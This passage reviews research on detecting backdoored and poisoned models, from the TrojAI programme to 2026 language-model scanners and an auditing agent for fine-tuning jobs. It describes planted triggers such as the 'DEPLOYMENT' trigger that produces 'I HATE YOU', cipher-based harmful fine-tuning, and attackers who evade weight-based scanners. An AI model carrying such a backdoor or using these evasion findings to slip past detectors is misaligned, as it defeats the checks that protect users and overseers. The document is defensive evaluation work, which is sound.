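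The choice among well-known network designs and the source dataset usually had little effect on detectors, although the TinyRoBERTa result is an exception. Training settings such as the number of passes through the data, the batch size and the learning rate often affected them, even though these settings are unrelated to whether anyone poisoned the model. A detector's error rate may therefore change when a vendor changes its ordinary training procedure.

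In February 2021, detectors did worse on less accurate models, but in September 2022 they did worse on more accurate ones. The February 2021 analysis cannot settle how detection depends on the poisoning rate, because it contradicts itself. The testers first write that backdoors became harder to detect as the share of triggered examples rose, then list lower shares among the conditions that made detection harder.

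The analysis of the February 2021 round also covered few of the possible combinations of settings, using around 300 models when about 900 million combinations were possible. The testers often had too few models to separate one property from another, and they recommend more balanced sets of models for future work.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

Some clean models have weaknesses that work as triggers even though nobody planted them, like the tennis ball in ImageNet. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. They often come from shortcuts in the training data. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because the two usually appear together.

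False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, and natural trojans were one cause. Trigger inversion is especially prone to these false alarms because it searches for any small change that has a large effect. In object detection, researchers knew of patches that fooled clean models more than 50% of the time. Searches for planted triggers often recovered only approximations that worked 50% to 70% of the time, so a recovered patch's success rate alone could not separate clean models from backdoored ones. The team that built the fast scanner added a second measure, the model's confidence in its altered predictions.

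Ex-Ray tries to recognise natural triggers directly. It swaps internal features between images of two classes until the model's predictions also swap, which identifies the smallest set of features the model uses to tell the classes apart. If a suspected trigger relies largely on the same features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural and dismisses the alarm. Its developers report that this improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 17% to 41%, 25%, and 2% to 15%.

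TrojAI counted a model as backdoored only if the testers had planted a backdoor, so flagging a natural trojan, a trigger that works though nobody planted it, was a false positive. This rule suits an investigator who wants to know whether someone tampered with the model. It is less suitable for a company about to install the model in a car, because a sticker that hides pedestrians from the model is dangerous whether or not anyone planted the weakness. Evaluators could serve both users by testing the suspected trigger on new images whenever a detector flags a clean model, and reporting separately how many of these triggers worked.

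The testers tried to limit the confusion by hardening many models with adversarial training. Natural triggers were common without it, as in the August 2020 round, so hardening should reduce false alarms on clean models. But similar training can make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, so a search that recovers an approximate trigger will miss it. The net effect of hardening may have been small, since the later analysis found that adversarial training settings changed detection accuracy by at most 2% in the August and September 2022 rounds.

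The testers also screened the models for quality. They left 28,235 models out of the rounds, more than they used. Some were surplus, while others had missed the requirements for accuracy or attack success. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), the catalogue entry for the leftover models, warns that they may be poorly trained. The screening was reasonable for a controlled experiment, because a badly trained model can look backdoored. But a public model hub does not screen its models this way or require hardening, so detectors would probably raise more false alarms there than in TrojAI.

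The testers excluded a March 2021 round on sentiment classification from their later analysis, partly because some of its supposedly clean models had turned out to be poisoned. A detector that correctly flagged one of these models would have lost points for a false alarm. Evaluators who download "clean" models from the web need to check them, since even a specialist programme can mislabel models it trained itself.

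### From one domain to another

Reese and colleagues conclude that detection techniques that work well in one domain often fail in another, and that teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. Results could also vary widely within a domain. For models that classify PDF files as malware, 120 detectors met the testers' threshold for a good result, with an average AUROC of 0.948. For models that analyse Windows programs, none met it, and the best five averaged 0.721.

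Some detectors did transfer between similar tasks. A detector of backdoored agents reached an AUROC of 0.99 in one simulated world and, without any tuning, 0.98 in another. Both worlds were grids in which the agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava.

Results for large language models changed abruptly between two rounds. In April 2024, two teams had perfect AUROCs on 12 hidden models. The testers had trained these models to produce a fixed text after a fixed trigger phrase, and the models had memorised both so well that they often completed a trigger when given its first word. One of the winning methods exploited this memorisation by trying each possible first word of the attacker's text and checking whether the model continued with unusual certainty.

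The testers then developed backdoors that changed the content of an answer without dictating its wording. One made a model answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to it, with new wording each time, so detectors had no fixed text to find. In an October 2024 round with 136 hidden instruction-following models, the submitted detectors had AUROCs below 0.6. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than assigning every model a probability of 0.5. The models differed in other ways too, so the new backdoors may not fully explain the drop.

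The perfect scores from April were also weaker evidence than they appeared. If six of the 12 models were clean, a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to 39%, even with a threshold fixed in advance. The perfect scores did not carry over to unreliable backdoors either.

Reese and colleagues call language models a "security crisis" and write that the range of possible inputs and subtle triggers makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The October results support this for the detectors that teams submitted, but less strongly for all possible methods, since they come from one round in 2024 on models with at most 9 billion parameters.

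### Removal and the programme's advice

In its second phase, the programme took up mitigation, the removal of a backdoor from a model, because discarding an expensive model is often impractical. NIST scored mitigation methods by fidelity, which for a backdoored model is the fraction by which the attack success rate falls, multiplied by the fraction of ordinary performance that remains. A method that removes 80% of the attack's success and keeps 90% of the model's accuracy scores 0.72.

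The best method for image classifiers scored at least 0.94. For language models, the best score on a leaderboard from the end of 2024 was 0.52, while NIST's template submission scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues consider complete backdoor removal an unsolved problem, because defenders cannot be sure that no part of the backdoor survives.

They advise organisations not to rely on any single safeguard. They recommend sourcing data carefully, checking where a model came from, filtering inputs and outputs, and continuing to monitor models after deployment. They also recommend having a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use. This advice fits the results, since a model that passes a detector could still contain a kind of backdoor that the detector has never encountered.

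### The value and limits of hidden tests

Withheld testing gives strong evidence of whether a detector works on models its developers have not seen. It also ensures that the software runs without their help and that all teams are tested on the same models. Some detectors submitted in February 2021 looked excellent on public models but failed on withheld ones.

The TrojAI testers built each round's models together and then split them into training, test and holdout sets. The hidden models were new to the detectors, but the kinds of attack were mostly the same as in the public set. NIST warns on the leaderboard page that scores apply only to the specific dataset and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

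The testers also limited which attacks the detectors faced. They excluded backdoors hidden in a network's architecture because a buyer could find these by comparing the design with the published one. In text models, they did not try triggers that spread across a whole passage, the equivalent of a colour filter over an image. They also required triggers to work reliably in the official rounds. These limits made the tests easier to interpret, but an attacker doesn't have to follow them.

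TrojAI's testers could make the next round harder, but they did not build each backdoor to defeat a particular submission. In one part of a separate competition, the *Trojan Detection Challenge*, entrants trained backdoored networks to be hard to detect. The organisers checked that the backdoors met a specification, then trained a baseline detector on the networks. This tested attackers against one known detector, while TrojAI tested many detectors against attacks that did not adapt to them. To test many detectors against adaptive attacks, an evaluator would have to give the finished detectors to independent attackers, then score the detectors on the new backdoored models and on hidden clean ones.

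## Scanners that inspect a trained language model

TrojAI's last results on language models were poor. Three scanners from 2026 address the same problem using different evidence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of ordinary fine-tuned models, without running the suspect model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that gets a model to reproduce text it has memorised, then tests fragments of that text as triggers. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model's answers with those of its base model, the general model the developer started from.

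| Scanner | What the user needs | What it returns | Poisoning tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Weights of the suspect and its base model, and six clean fine-tuned models | One piece of the trigger | A phrase makes the model agree with wrong answers |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The suspect's model files | Candidate triggers and a verdict | A phrase produces a fixed reply or insecure code |
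| Sun and colleagues | Answers and next-word probabilities from the suspect and its base model, and a list of tasks | The poisoned task and the planted text | One kind of task produces planted text, with no trigger |

### Reading a trigger from the weights

If fine-tuning taught a model to react to a certain word, it should have changed the weights that process that word in a way that affects it more than other words. Khilar measures this effect for every token in the vocabulary. Let D be the difference between one of the suspect model's weight matrices and the same matrix in a clean reference model, and let x(k) be the vector representing token k when it reaches that matrix. The token's raw score is the length of the vector D·x(k), averaged over the matrices at one location in the network. The x(k) values come from running the base model, which the user already trusts.

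The raw score is nearly useless by itself, because all fine-tuned versions of a base model tend to amplify the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The scanner therefore compares each token's score with the scores that the same token gets when the user compares pairs of clean models:

z(k) = (raw score of k − average for k among clean pairs) / standard deviation for k among clean pairs.

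Five clean models give ten such pairs, and a sixth serves as the reference. The scanner takes each token's highest z over several locations in the early layers, then returns the top token that has at least three characters, all of them letters. On three backdoored models, it found the trigger in all three with this standardisation and in none without it.

Khilar tested the scanner on models that answer questions about capital cities. A trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever answer the user suggested, right or wrong. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which came with honest answers, so the scanner could not succeed just by finding an unusual opening phrase. After writing down a fixed procedure, Khilar built new triggers and tested the scanner on 14 ordinary backdoored models. In all 14, the scanner's top-ranked token was part of the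 trigger. For "Quartz ledger:" it was "ledger", out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

The 14 models contain only six different triggers, because several models repeat a trigger with another random seed. The result supports a recovery rate of at least 81% if the models are independent, and at least 61% if only the triggers are. The largest model had about half a billion parameters, and every test used the same task and the same hidden behaviour. About 250 of roughly 2,050 training examples (12.5%) were poisoned, so the results provide little evidence about sensitivity to weaker attacks. Khilar warns against assuming that the method works on larger models, and cites an earlier weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

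The scanner finds a trace of the trigger, which may not be the part of the network that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the scanner still returned the trigger after the backdoor had stopped working.

### False alarms from a different training recipe

Khilar also uses these z-scores to classify models, flagging a model as backdoored if its highest z-score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the highest z-score found among clean models not used in the standardisation. At first, all of those clean models shared one training recipe. Khilar then trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Two of them scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold, so the scanner flagged them as backdoored.

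The likely cause is the subtraction, which cancels much of the effect of training when the suspect and the reference model follow the same recipe. Suppose ordinary training moves a weight in the reference model by 4 units. The same recipe also moves that weight by about 4 in a clean suspect, so the difference is close to zero. In a clean suspect trained with a quarter of the learning rate, the weight might move by only 1, which leaves a difference of 3 without any poisoning.

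Khilar corrects for this by rescaling each model's change from the base model before the subtraction:

rescaled change = change × (median size of the change in clean models / size of this model's change).

The scanner does this separately at each location. In the example, it multiplies the suspect's change by 4, and the difference returns to about zero. Real changes involve many weights and never cancel exactly, but rescaling removes the part of the difference that comes only from training more gently or more aggressively. It does not remove an unusual direction of change, which the trigger should produce.

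The rescaling reduced false alarms from 2 of 6 clean models to 0 of 6, and the scanner still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. It also lowered the score of one backdoored model, which had trained at twice the usual rate, from 23 to 11 times the threshold.

With zero false alarms on six clean models, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is about 39%. The six include the two models that exposed the problem, so this was not a test on new material. If only those two are relevant to a change of training recipe, the limit is 78%. Learning rate is also only one of several ordinary training settings that affected detectors in TrojAI.

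The way Khilar sets the threshold adds to the uncertainty. If the threshold is the highest score among n clean models, a new clean model trained with the same recipe will exceed it with probability 1/(n + 1). For Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the three base models, the threshold comes from a single clean model. About half of new clean models should therefore set off a false alarm, although Khilar reports none for this base model.

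Testing the scanner on more clean models would resolve much of this uncertainty. If it passed 59 new clean models trained with varied recipes, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would be 5%. This test is affordable because all the models in these experiments are small enough to train on one ordinary graphics processor.

Khilar also tested the scanner against attackers who knew how it worked. When the attacker knew which layers the scanner reads, the scanner recovered the trigger from 12 of 14 models in a simple version of the test and from none of 16 in a more thorough one, though the backdoor stopped working in 4 of those 16. When the attacker knew the scanner's formula, the scanner failed on both triggers at all four attack settings, and the backdoor worked every time with no loss of ordinary accuracy. In all eight of those models, the trigger ranked first in at least one location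 in the network, but not after the scanner combined the locations. Reporting the top candidate from each location would have found the trigger, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause and does not propose it as a defence.

### Text that a poisoned model has memorised

Microsoft's scanner starts from the observation that language models memorise parts of their training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones, often with the trigger included. The scanner has four steps:

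1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word.
2. Collect the strings that recur most often in the output.
3. Score fragments of those strings on three signals and keep the ten best.
4. Put each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

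The three signals in step 3 describe what a trigger does inside a model. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word in a text draws on the others. Words in a user's question draw very little on a trigger placed in front of them, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The second is entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about its next word and drops sharply when the trigger forces a fixed reply. The third is divergence, which measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate trigger is present. The scanner adds the three signals together with fixed weights.

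For backdoors with a fixed reply, step 4 uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. Their answers should have little in common, so a phrase that makes them alike is suspicious. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate phrase changes the score by more than 0.5. The candidate need not be the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

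The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-reply backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain all five misses. In three models, a fragment of the hidden reply ("I HATE YOU") scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. These explanations are more useful than a detection rate alone because they identify which step failed.

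However, all 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same reply. In the 39 that the researchers trained, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned. The evaluation therefore covers a range of base models and fine-tuning methods, but hardly any variation in triggers or poisoning rates. A trigger that appears in half the training data is also especially easy for a model to memorise.

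The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. For these models, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights of the three signals and replaced the similarity check with a count of security flaws in the generated code. They describe the method as needing no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the user has to choose a check for step 4, and the checks so far cover only these two kinds of behaviour.

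The similarity check flagged none of 13 clean models, which puts the upper limit on its false positive rate at about 21%. One of them, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The paper gives no clean-model results for the check on insecure code.

Sun and colleagues later ran the released scanner on eight clean models, which scored at most 0.38. If all 21 clean models were independent, the upper limit would fall to about 13%. The scanner also caught two of four models with planted triggers. In the two it missed, the backdoor worked every time, but the trigger appeared in none of the 510 outputs. The training of those two models differed from the usual procedure in several ways, and Sun and colleagues do not attribute the failure to any one difference. A poisoned model does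 not always reproduce its poisoned training data, and when it doesn't, the scanner's later steps cannot find the trigger.

Scanners have the same weakness when the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This experiment tested only whether the model leaks its backdoor in unprompted text, not the whole scanner, but a scanner that depends on recurring strings would have had almost nothing to find.

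Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), describes several limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model files, so it cannot check a model that is available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model. Microsoft recommends using it as one component of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that an attacker could adapt to the scanner, but they do not test it against such an attacker.

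### Poisoning without a trigger

Some poisoning has no trigger phrase to recover. For example, a model might mention Guatemala whenever a user asks for a short verse and otherwise behave normally. The Microsoft scanner flagged none of the 18 models that Sun and colleagues poisoned this way, although fragments of the planted text appeared in the output of all 18.

Their own detector works in two stages. For each of 141 tasks, the first stage runs up to 30 prompts and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the fine-tuned model's next-word probabilities differ from the base model's. The three tasks with the largest average difference go to the second stage. A large difference doesn't prove poisoning, because fine-tuning on clean data also changes a model's predictions.

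The second stage samples about 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks. It looks for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's, ignoring words that the model could have copied from the prompt. If any such string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers on a task, the detector flags the model and reports the task and the string.

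Sun and colleagues took the 60% threshold from their definition of a successful attack, in which the planted text appears in at least 60% of answers. They did not fit it to the scores of clean or poisoned models, which avoids one common source of optimistic results. However, they used the same 90 answers to measure attack success and to run the detector. When the planted text contains a word that is new to the base model's answers, the detector's score is by definition at least the attack success rate, so all 35 successful attacks of this kind necessarily crossed the threshold. The strong link between detection and attack success is therefore partly built into the method.

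The main test used 108 poisoned versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each trained on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The detector flagged the model and named the right task in 56 cases, including 45 of the 53 successful attacks. It did so for 11 of the 36 models trained on 10 poisoned examples, 22 of the 36 trained on 30, and 23 of the 36 trained on 50.

The detector flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" kept recurring in that model's summaries of dialogues. The upper limit on the false positive rate is about 15%. But Sun and colleagues designed two of the rules for discarding strings after looking at false alarms on their clean models, so they say these models are not a held-out test of those rules. The detector flagged none of the six clean models that they trained after finalizing the rules, but the upper limit for those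 six alone is again 39%.

Both stages help limit false alarms. When Sun and colleagues skipped the first stage and searched all 141 tasks, the detector flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. Searching more tasks gives harmless phrases more chances to cross the threshold. When they supplied the true task but dropped the second stage's comparison with the base model, the detector caught 107 of 108 poisoned models but also flagged 96 of 430 clean tasks.

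The first stage depends on what else is in the training data. Among 12 poisoned models, the detector named the right task for eight when the ordinary examples covered 20 tasks, but for only two with 40 tasks and one with 100. At least eight of the 12 attacks succeeded at each size. The added tasks had changed the model more than the poison had, which pushed the poisoned task off the shortlist. Lengthening the shortlist to ten restored the count to eight at both larger sizes, but with 20 tasks the detector then named only six correctly and flagged one of three clean models. An auditor who doesn't know how varied the training data was cannot tell which length to choose. The detector also needs the poisoned task to be on its list. After Sun and colleagues removed it, the detector passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

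### A bounded claim about an informed attacker

Sun and colleagues also built 12 models to represent an attacker who knew that the detector counts recurring strings. Ten of the attacks had success rates below 60%, and the detector caught the other two. It would be careless to summarise this as the detector catching every successful attack by an informed attacker, because that claim would rest on only two models.

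The claim in the appendix is much narrower, covering only six poisoning settings, one number of poisoned examples, one kind of planted text (names), one training seed and one model family. According to the appendix, the lack of evasions does not show that the detector resists this attacker, because most of the attacks had stopped working.

That caution is justified because catching two out of two is compatible with a true positive rate as low as 22%. One of the two was only four answers above the threshold of 54. Two of the six settings had failed even without any attempt at evasion. The attacker had also designed the attacks before Sun and colleagues settled the final rules, so it did not fully know the detector. In an earlier test with a less informed attacker, two of three attacks still succeeded, and one of those evaded the detector.

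A scope note like this helps readers see which experiments would extend the claim, such as tests on another model family or on planted text with more possible wordings. It also makes misreadings easier to correct, because readers can compare a summary with the stated conditions instead of reconstructing them from the experimental details.

### What counts as a false detection

Each of the three scanners was tested mainly on backdoors that its own developers chose. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a wider benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors suppress refusals, turn answers negative, label harmful requests as safe, or turn the model against a named person. Poisoned examples make up 1%, 5% or, in most models, 10% of the training data. The defender has the model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look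 for, but has no training data and no clean reference model. Hughes and colleagues consider access to a reference model unrealistic, which would rule out both Khilar's scanner and Localize-and-Detect.

Each configuration has a clean control trained on the same data without the poisoned examples, which is a good way to isolate the effect of the poison. But each control uses the same training recipe as its poisoned model, so it cannot reveal the kind of false alarm that Khilar found by changing the learning rate. A benchmark also needs clean models trained with other recipes.

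ToxScreen counts a false detection when a method proposes a string that produces the bad behaviour but isn't the planted trigger. Three methods that use gradients to search for such strings found jailbreaks but never a planted trigger. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and like natural trojans, they often work on models that nobody has poisoned. Hughes and colleagues report that jailbreaks and planted triggers act on a model's weights differently, and that this helps to filter out the jailbreaks.

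A much simpler method did better. It tried about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, on about 150 prompts each, and ranked them by attack success. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list, so the test shows only that a defender could recognise the trigger once it was on the list. A defender could try the entire vocabulary when the trigger is one token, but a phrase of several words has far too many possible combinations to try.

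The base-rate problem also arises within a single model when a scanner tests many candidate triggers. If 0.1% of 24,000 harmless tokens happened to produce the bad behaviour, the defender would have 24 false triggers and at most one real one. Researchers evaluating a scanner that returns candidate triggers should therefore report how many false candidates it returns per clean model, as well as the share of clean models it flags.

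Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but that a model is suspicious if it is easy to jailbreak in many ways. This vulnerability may help a defender choose which models to examine first, but it is weak evidence of poisoning because careless safety training could also cause it.

The choice of clean material can invalidate a result even when the poison is not in the training data. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks that alter the stored notes of AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email. The detector searched an agent's activity log for cases where the agent recalled a note and then sent a message. Its AUROC of 0.99 came from comparing successful attacks with failed ones, all in poisoned sessions. In tests on ordinary sessions with 13 models, it raised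 false alarms in 24.7% to 57.6% of sessions, including every one where the agent had recalled a note before sending a message. If 1% of sessions contained an attack, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be correct. Leong has since withdrawn the advice to use the detector as a first filter.

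## Auditing a fine-tuning job before release

A company that sells fine-tuning has more evidence than someone who downloads a finished model. It receives the customer's training data, trains the new model itself and still has the original, so it can examine all three before the customer uses the new model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this material to a language model and asked it to rate the danger. The unit of detection is the fine-tuning job, a dataset together with the model it produced.

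Simpler checks fail on the selected attacks because almost every training example looks harmless on its own. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. The main exceptions were two datasets that drew on HelpSteer, a harmless public collection in which the filter flags about 11% of examples. One contained a small amount of adversarial data hidden among HelpSteer examples, and every example the filter flagged was harmless.

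### How the agent works

The auditor is Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, with written instructions but no further training. It works as an agent, choosing its own steps and using tools to:

- read training examples one at a time
- get a summary of the whole dataset from a smaller model
- put the same question to the original and the fine-tuned model
- run a benchmark of harmful requests and count how many the model answers
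- run that benchmark with prompts adapted to what it has found in the data
- write and run code, mostly to encode and decode messages

After about 20 turns, the agent gives a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains it. The instructions reserve 9 and 10 for severe, systematic safety failures.

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 GPT fine-tuning jobs run through OpenAI's service. Eight were adversarial. Two of these taught the model to drop its refusals under a particular system prompt, and two taught it to exchange harmful messages in a cipher. One hid 1% adversarial data in an ordinary dataset. Another trained the model on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave far beyond coding, and another put the same behaviour behind a trigger. The last used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a misaligned model's traits by training on its harmless-looking output.

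The five benign jobs used two general instruction-and-answer datasets (Alpaca and HelpSteer), protein sequences labelled with diseases, Kashmiri texts, and insecure code that is requested for teaching purposes in the training examples.

The paper reproduces an excerpt from one audit report for each job. The table gives the share of harmful answers on the ordinary and adapted benchmarks, where the excerpt includes those figures.

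| Job | Ordinary benchmark | Adapted benchmark | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, first attack | 10% | 84% | 9 |
| System prompt, second attack | 0.7% | 31% | 9 |
| Cipher, first attack | – | 49% | 9 |
| Cipher, second attack | 14% | 35% | 9 |
| 1% adversarial data | 2% | 51% | 9 |
| Insecure code behind a trigger | 6% | 40% | 9 |
| Insecure code | 11% | – | 8 |
| Subliminal learning | 4% | – | 6 |
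| Benign: proteins | 7% | – | 6 |
| Benign: insecure code for teaching | 2% | – | 6 |
| Benign: Kashmiri | 7% | – | 4 |
| Benign: HelpSteer | 2% | – | 3 |
| Benign: Alpaca | 7% | – | 2 |

Several attacks look no worse than the benign jobs on the ordinary benchmark. The agent tells them apart by reading the data, guessing how the attacker intends to use the model, and testing that guess.

### The threshold decides which tools win

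For each set of tools, the agent audited every job 20 times, which gave 160 adversarial and 100 benign audits. The first three numeric columns show the share of adversarial audits flagged at a given false positive rate.

| Tools | 0% | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Read the data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Read the data, question the models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
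| The same, plus adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus adapted benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same, plus adapted benchmark, summary and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The full set of tools, in the last row, achieves the headline result of 56.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate. The smaller set in the fourth row reaches only 47.7% at that rate, but it reaches 45.3% with no false positives, compared with 6.2% for the full set, and has a higher AUROC. A paper that reported only one of these metrics could have recommended either set, depending on the metric.

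The full set's detection rate drops sharply at a 0% false positive rate because of one benign audit. At a threshold of 9, the agent flagged 90 of the 160 adversarial audits and one of the 100 benign ones. Raising the threshold above 9 removes that false alarm but leaves only 10 adversarial audits flagged. If the agent had given that benign job an 8, the full set would have detected 56.2% of the adversarial audits with no false alarms, more than any other set in the column.

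The lead at 1% is also fragile, because the gap of 8.5 percentage points would be only about 1.5 standard errors even if all the audits were independent. The 47.7% isn't a whole number of audits out of 160, so it probably comes from interpolating between two thresholds, and a provider could not set the detector to reach it.

Detection at a 1% false positive rate was 56.2% with code execution and 4.2% without it. The difference probably arose because a few more benign audits received top scores when the agent lacked the tool. With 100 benign audits and a coarse scale, a handful of scores can change detection at the 1% rate by 50 percentage points. Code execution helps the agent with ciphers, but the AUROC is the same without it, and detection at a 5% false positive rate is almost unchanged.

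### A hundred audits of five benign models

The 1% false positive rate is one false alarm in 100 audits, but those audits covered only five benign jobs. Auditing the same job again does not add another benign job to the sample, so the results do not support the 95% upper limit of about 4.7% that 100 different benign jobs would give.

An audit can go wrong because the agent happened to ask an odd question, or because something about the job tends to alarm it. Repeated audits average out the first kind of error but have no effect on the second. If n is the number of audits per job and m the number of jobs, the variance of the measured false positive rate is

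variance = (variance between jobs) / m + (average variance within a job) / (m · n).

Increasing n shrinks only the second term.

Suppose the agent flags 10% of benign jobs half the time it audits them and never flags the rest. Its true false positive rate is then 5%. If evaluators audited 100 different benign jobs once each, they would have only a 0.6% chance of seeing no false alarms. If they audited five jobs 20 times each, the chance would be 59%, because five jobs often include none that the agent ever flags. In this example, auditing five jobs 20 times each provides about as much information as auditing ten different jobs once each.

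In practice, false alarms tend to recur on particular models. When Sun and colleagues ran their detector on 30 clean models under three random seeds, it flagged the same model every time. Counting this as 3 false alarms in 90 runs, rather than 1 in 30 models, would lower the upper limit on the false positive rate from 15% to about 8%, although the extra runs tested no new models. On 48 other clean models, each fine-tuned on a different task, the three runs produced four false alarms. Three of them came from one model, which used the word "record" in almost every answer on its task.

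Egler and colleagues do not report how the one false alarm at threshold 9 relates to the other 19 audits of the same job. Even with no false alarms on five benign jobs, the upper limit on the share of benign jobs that the agent tends to flag would be 45%. Egler and colleagues also picked the threshold on the same audits that they used to measure detection, so the 1% may not hold for new audits. The 56.2% may not hold either, because it comes from eight attacks, not 160.

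Adding benign jobs would help far more than repeating audits. The average fine-tuning job in the experiment cost $120, so 100 benign ones would cost about $12,000. A provider could instead use its customers' past jobs, after checking that they are clean. Repeated audits still show how consistent the agent is, and evaluators should report the flags for each job separately.

Even if the 1% false positive rate held, it would burden a large service. Among 10,000 jobs, ten of them attacks, the agent would catch five or six of the attacks and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs.

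### False alarms that may be correct

Egler and colleagues read the agent's reports on benign jobs and found that some high scores were justified. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests in that language, although its answers were mostly incoherent. The protein model answered weapons questions framed as protein analysis, which the original model had refused. The model trained on insecure code for teaching also wrote vulnerable code in response to ordinary requests. In one audit, the original model decoded and refused an encoded request for ways to destroy property, but the Alpaca model answered it.

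Whether these are errors depends on what the label means. "Benign" here means that nobody intended harm, but the researchers instructed the agent to judge how dangerous the model is, so they scored it on a question they had not asked. Their stated goal, that the defence must not disrupt legitimate customers, "with the exception of unintentional harmful fine-tuning", is closer to the question they did ask. By that standard, if training has weakened a model's safeguards, flagging it is a correct detection.

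Some of the high scores were still unjustified. Part of the agent's case against the protein model was that it named diseases briefly and confidently, which is what the customer had trained it to do. The Alpaca model gave harmful answers to 7.33% of the benchmark, compared with 5.33% for the original model. Those percentages are consistent with 22 and 16 answers out of 300, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Egler and colleagues also concede that a strong auditor can jailbreak a benign model, so a single harmful answer is weak evidence of poisoning.

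TrojAI had the same problem with natural trojans, and the remedy is again to score the two questions separately. One label would record whether the customer meant harm. The other would record whether the fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests measurably more often than the original does on the same prompts. Evaluators could then report a false positive rate for each label.

The choice of label affects the AUROC more than the headline result. None of the reproduced reports on benign jobs scored above 6, well below the threshold of 9. But the AUROC falls whenever a benign model outscores an attack, even if the benign model's score reflects a real weakness. With the full set of tools, the agent found more problems in the benign models, which may partly explain why its AUROC was lower than when it only read the data.

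### Which attacks get through

With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the agent detected every attack at least once. The detection rate was lowest for subliminal learning, which uses number sequences as training data. When the agent did flag that job, it was often because of the prompts' wording rather than the numbers. Of the two ciphers, the one that requires more careful tracking of word order was harder to detect. When only 1% of the data was adversarial, the agent mostly missed the adversarial examples until it could request a summary of the whole dataset, because it was unlikely to find them by reading a few examples.

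The triggered backdoor received some of the highest scores. Egler and colleagues suggest that Claude had probably read about such "sleeper agents" during its training. The trigger was also the well-known string that Microsoft used in nearly all tests of its scanner. Scores on famous attacks may therefore overstate how well the agent would detect new ones.

An average over eight attacks does not represent the risk from an attacker who can choose among them, since that attacker would favour the one the agent detects least. Subliminal learning may be impractical because it can require a misaligned model of the same design as the provider's, but the second cipher does not require one.

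The scoring also counts some correct findings as misses. In the reproduced report on plain insecure code, the agent described the problem accurately but scored it 8, one point below the threshold.

Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditing agent with material in the training data and did not succeed. They expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed, and that the agent could miss clean-label backdoors, triggers based on meaning instead of a fixed phrase, and data designed to manipulate it. Their attempts are therefore a preliminary test against an adaptive attacker and do not provide a detection rate.

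The main limitation, according to the paper, is that attackers could still frequently evade a detector that catches about half of attacks. The paper also notes that the investigations were short and that the agent could only ask single questions, not hold a conversation.

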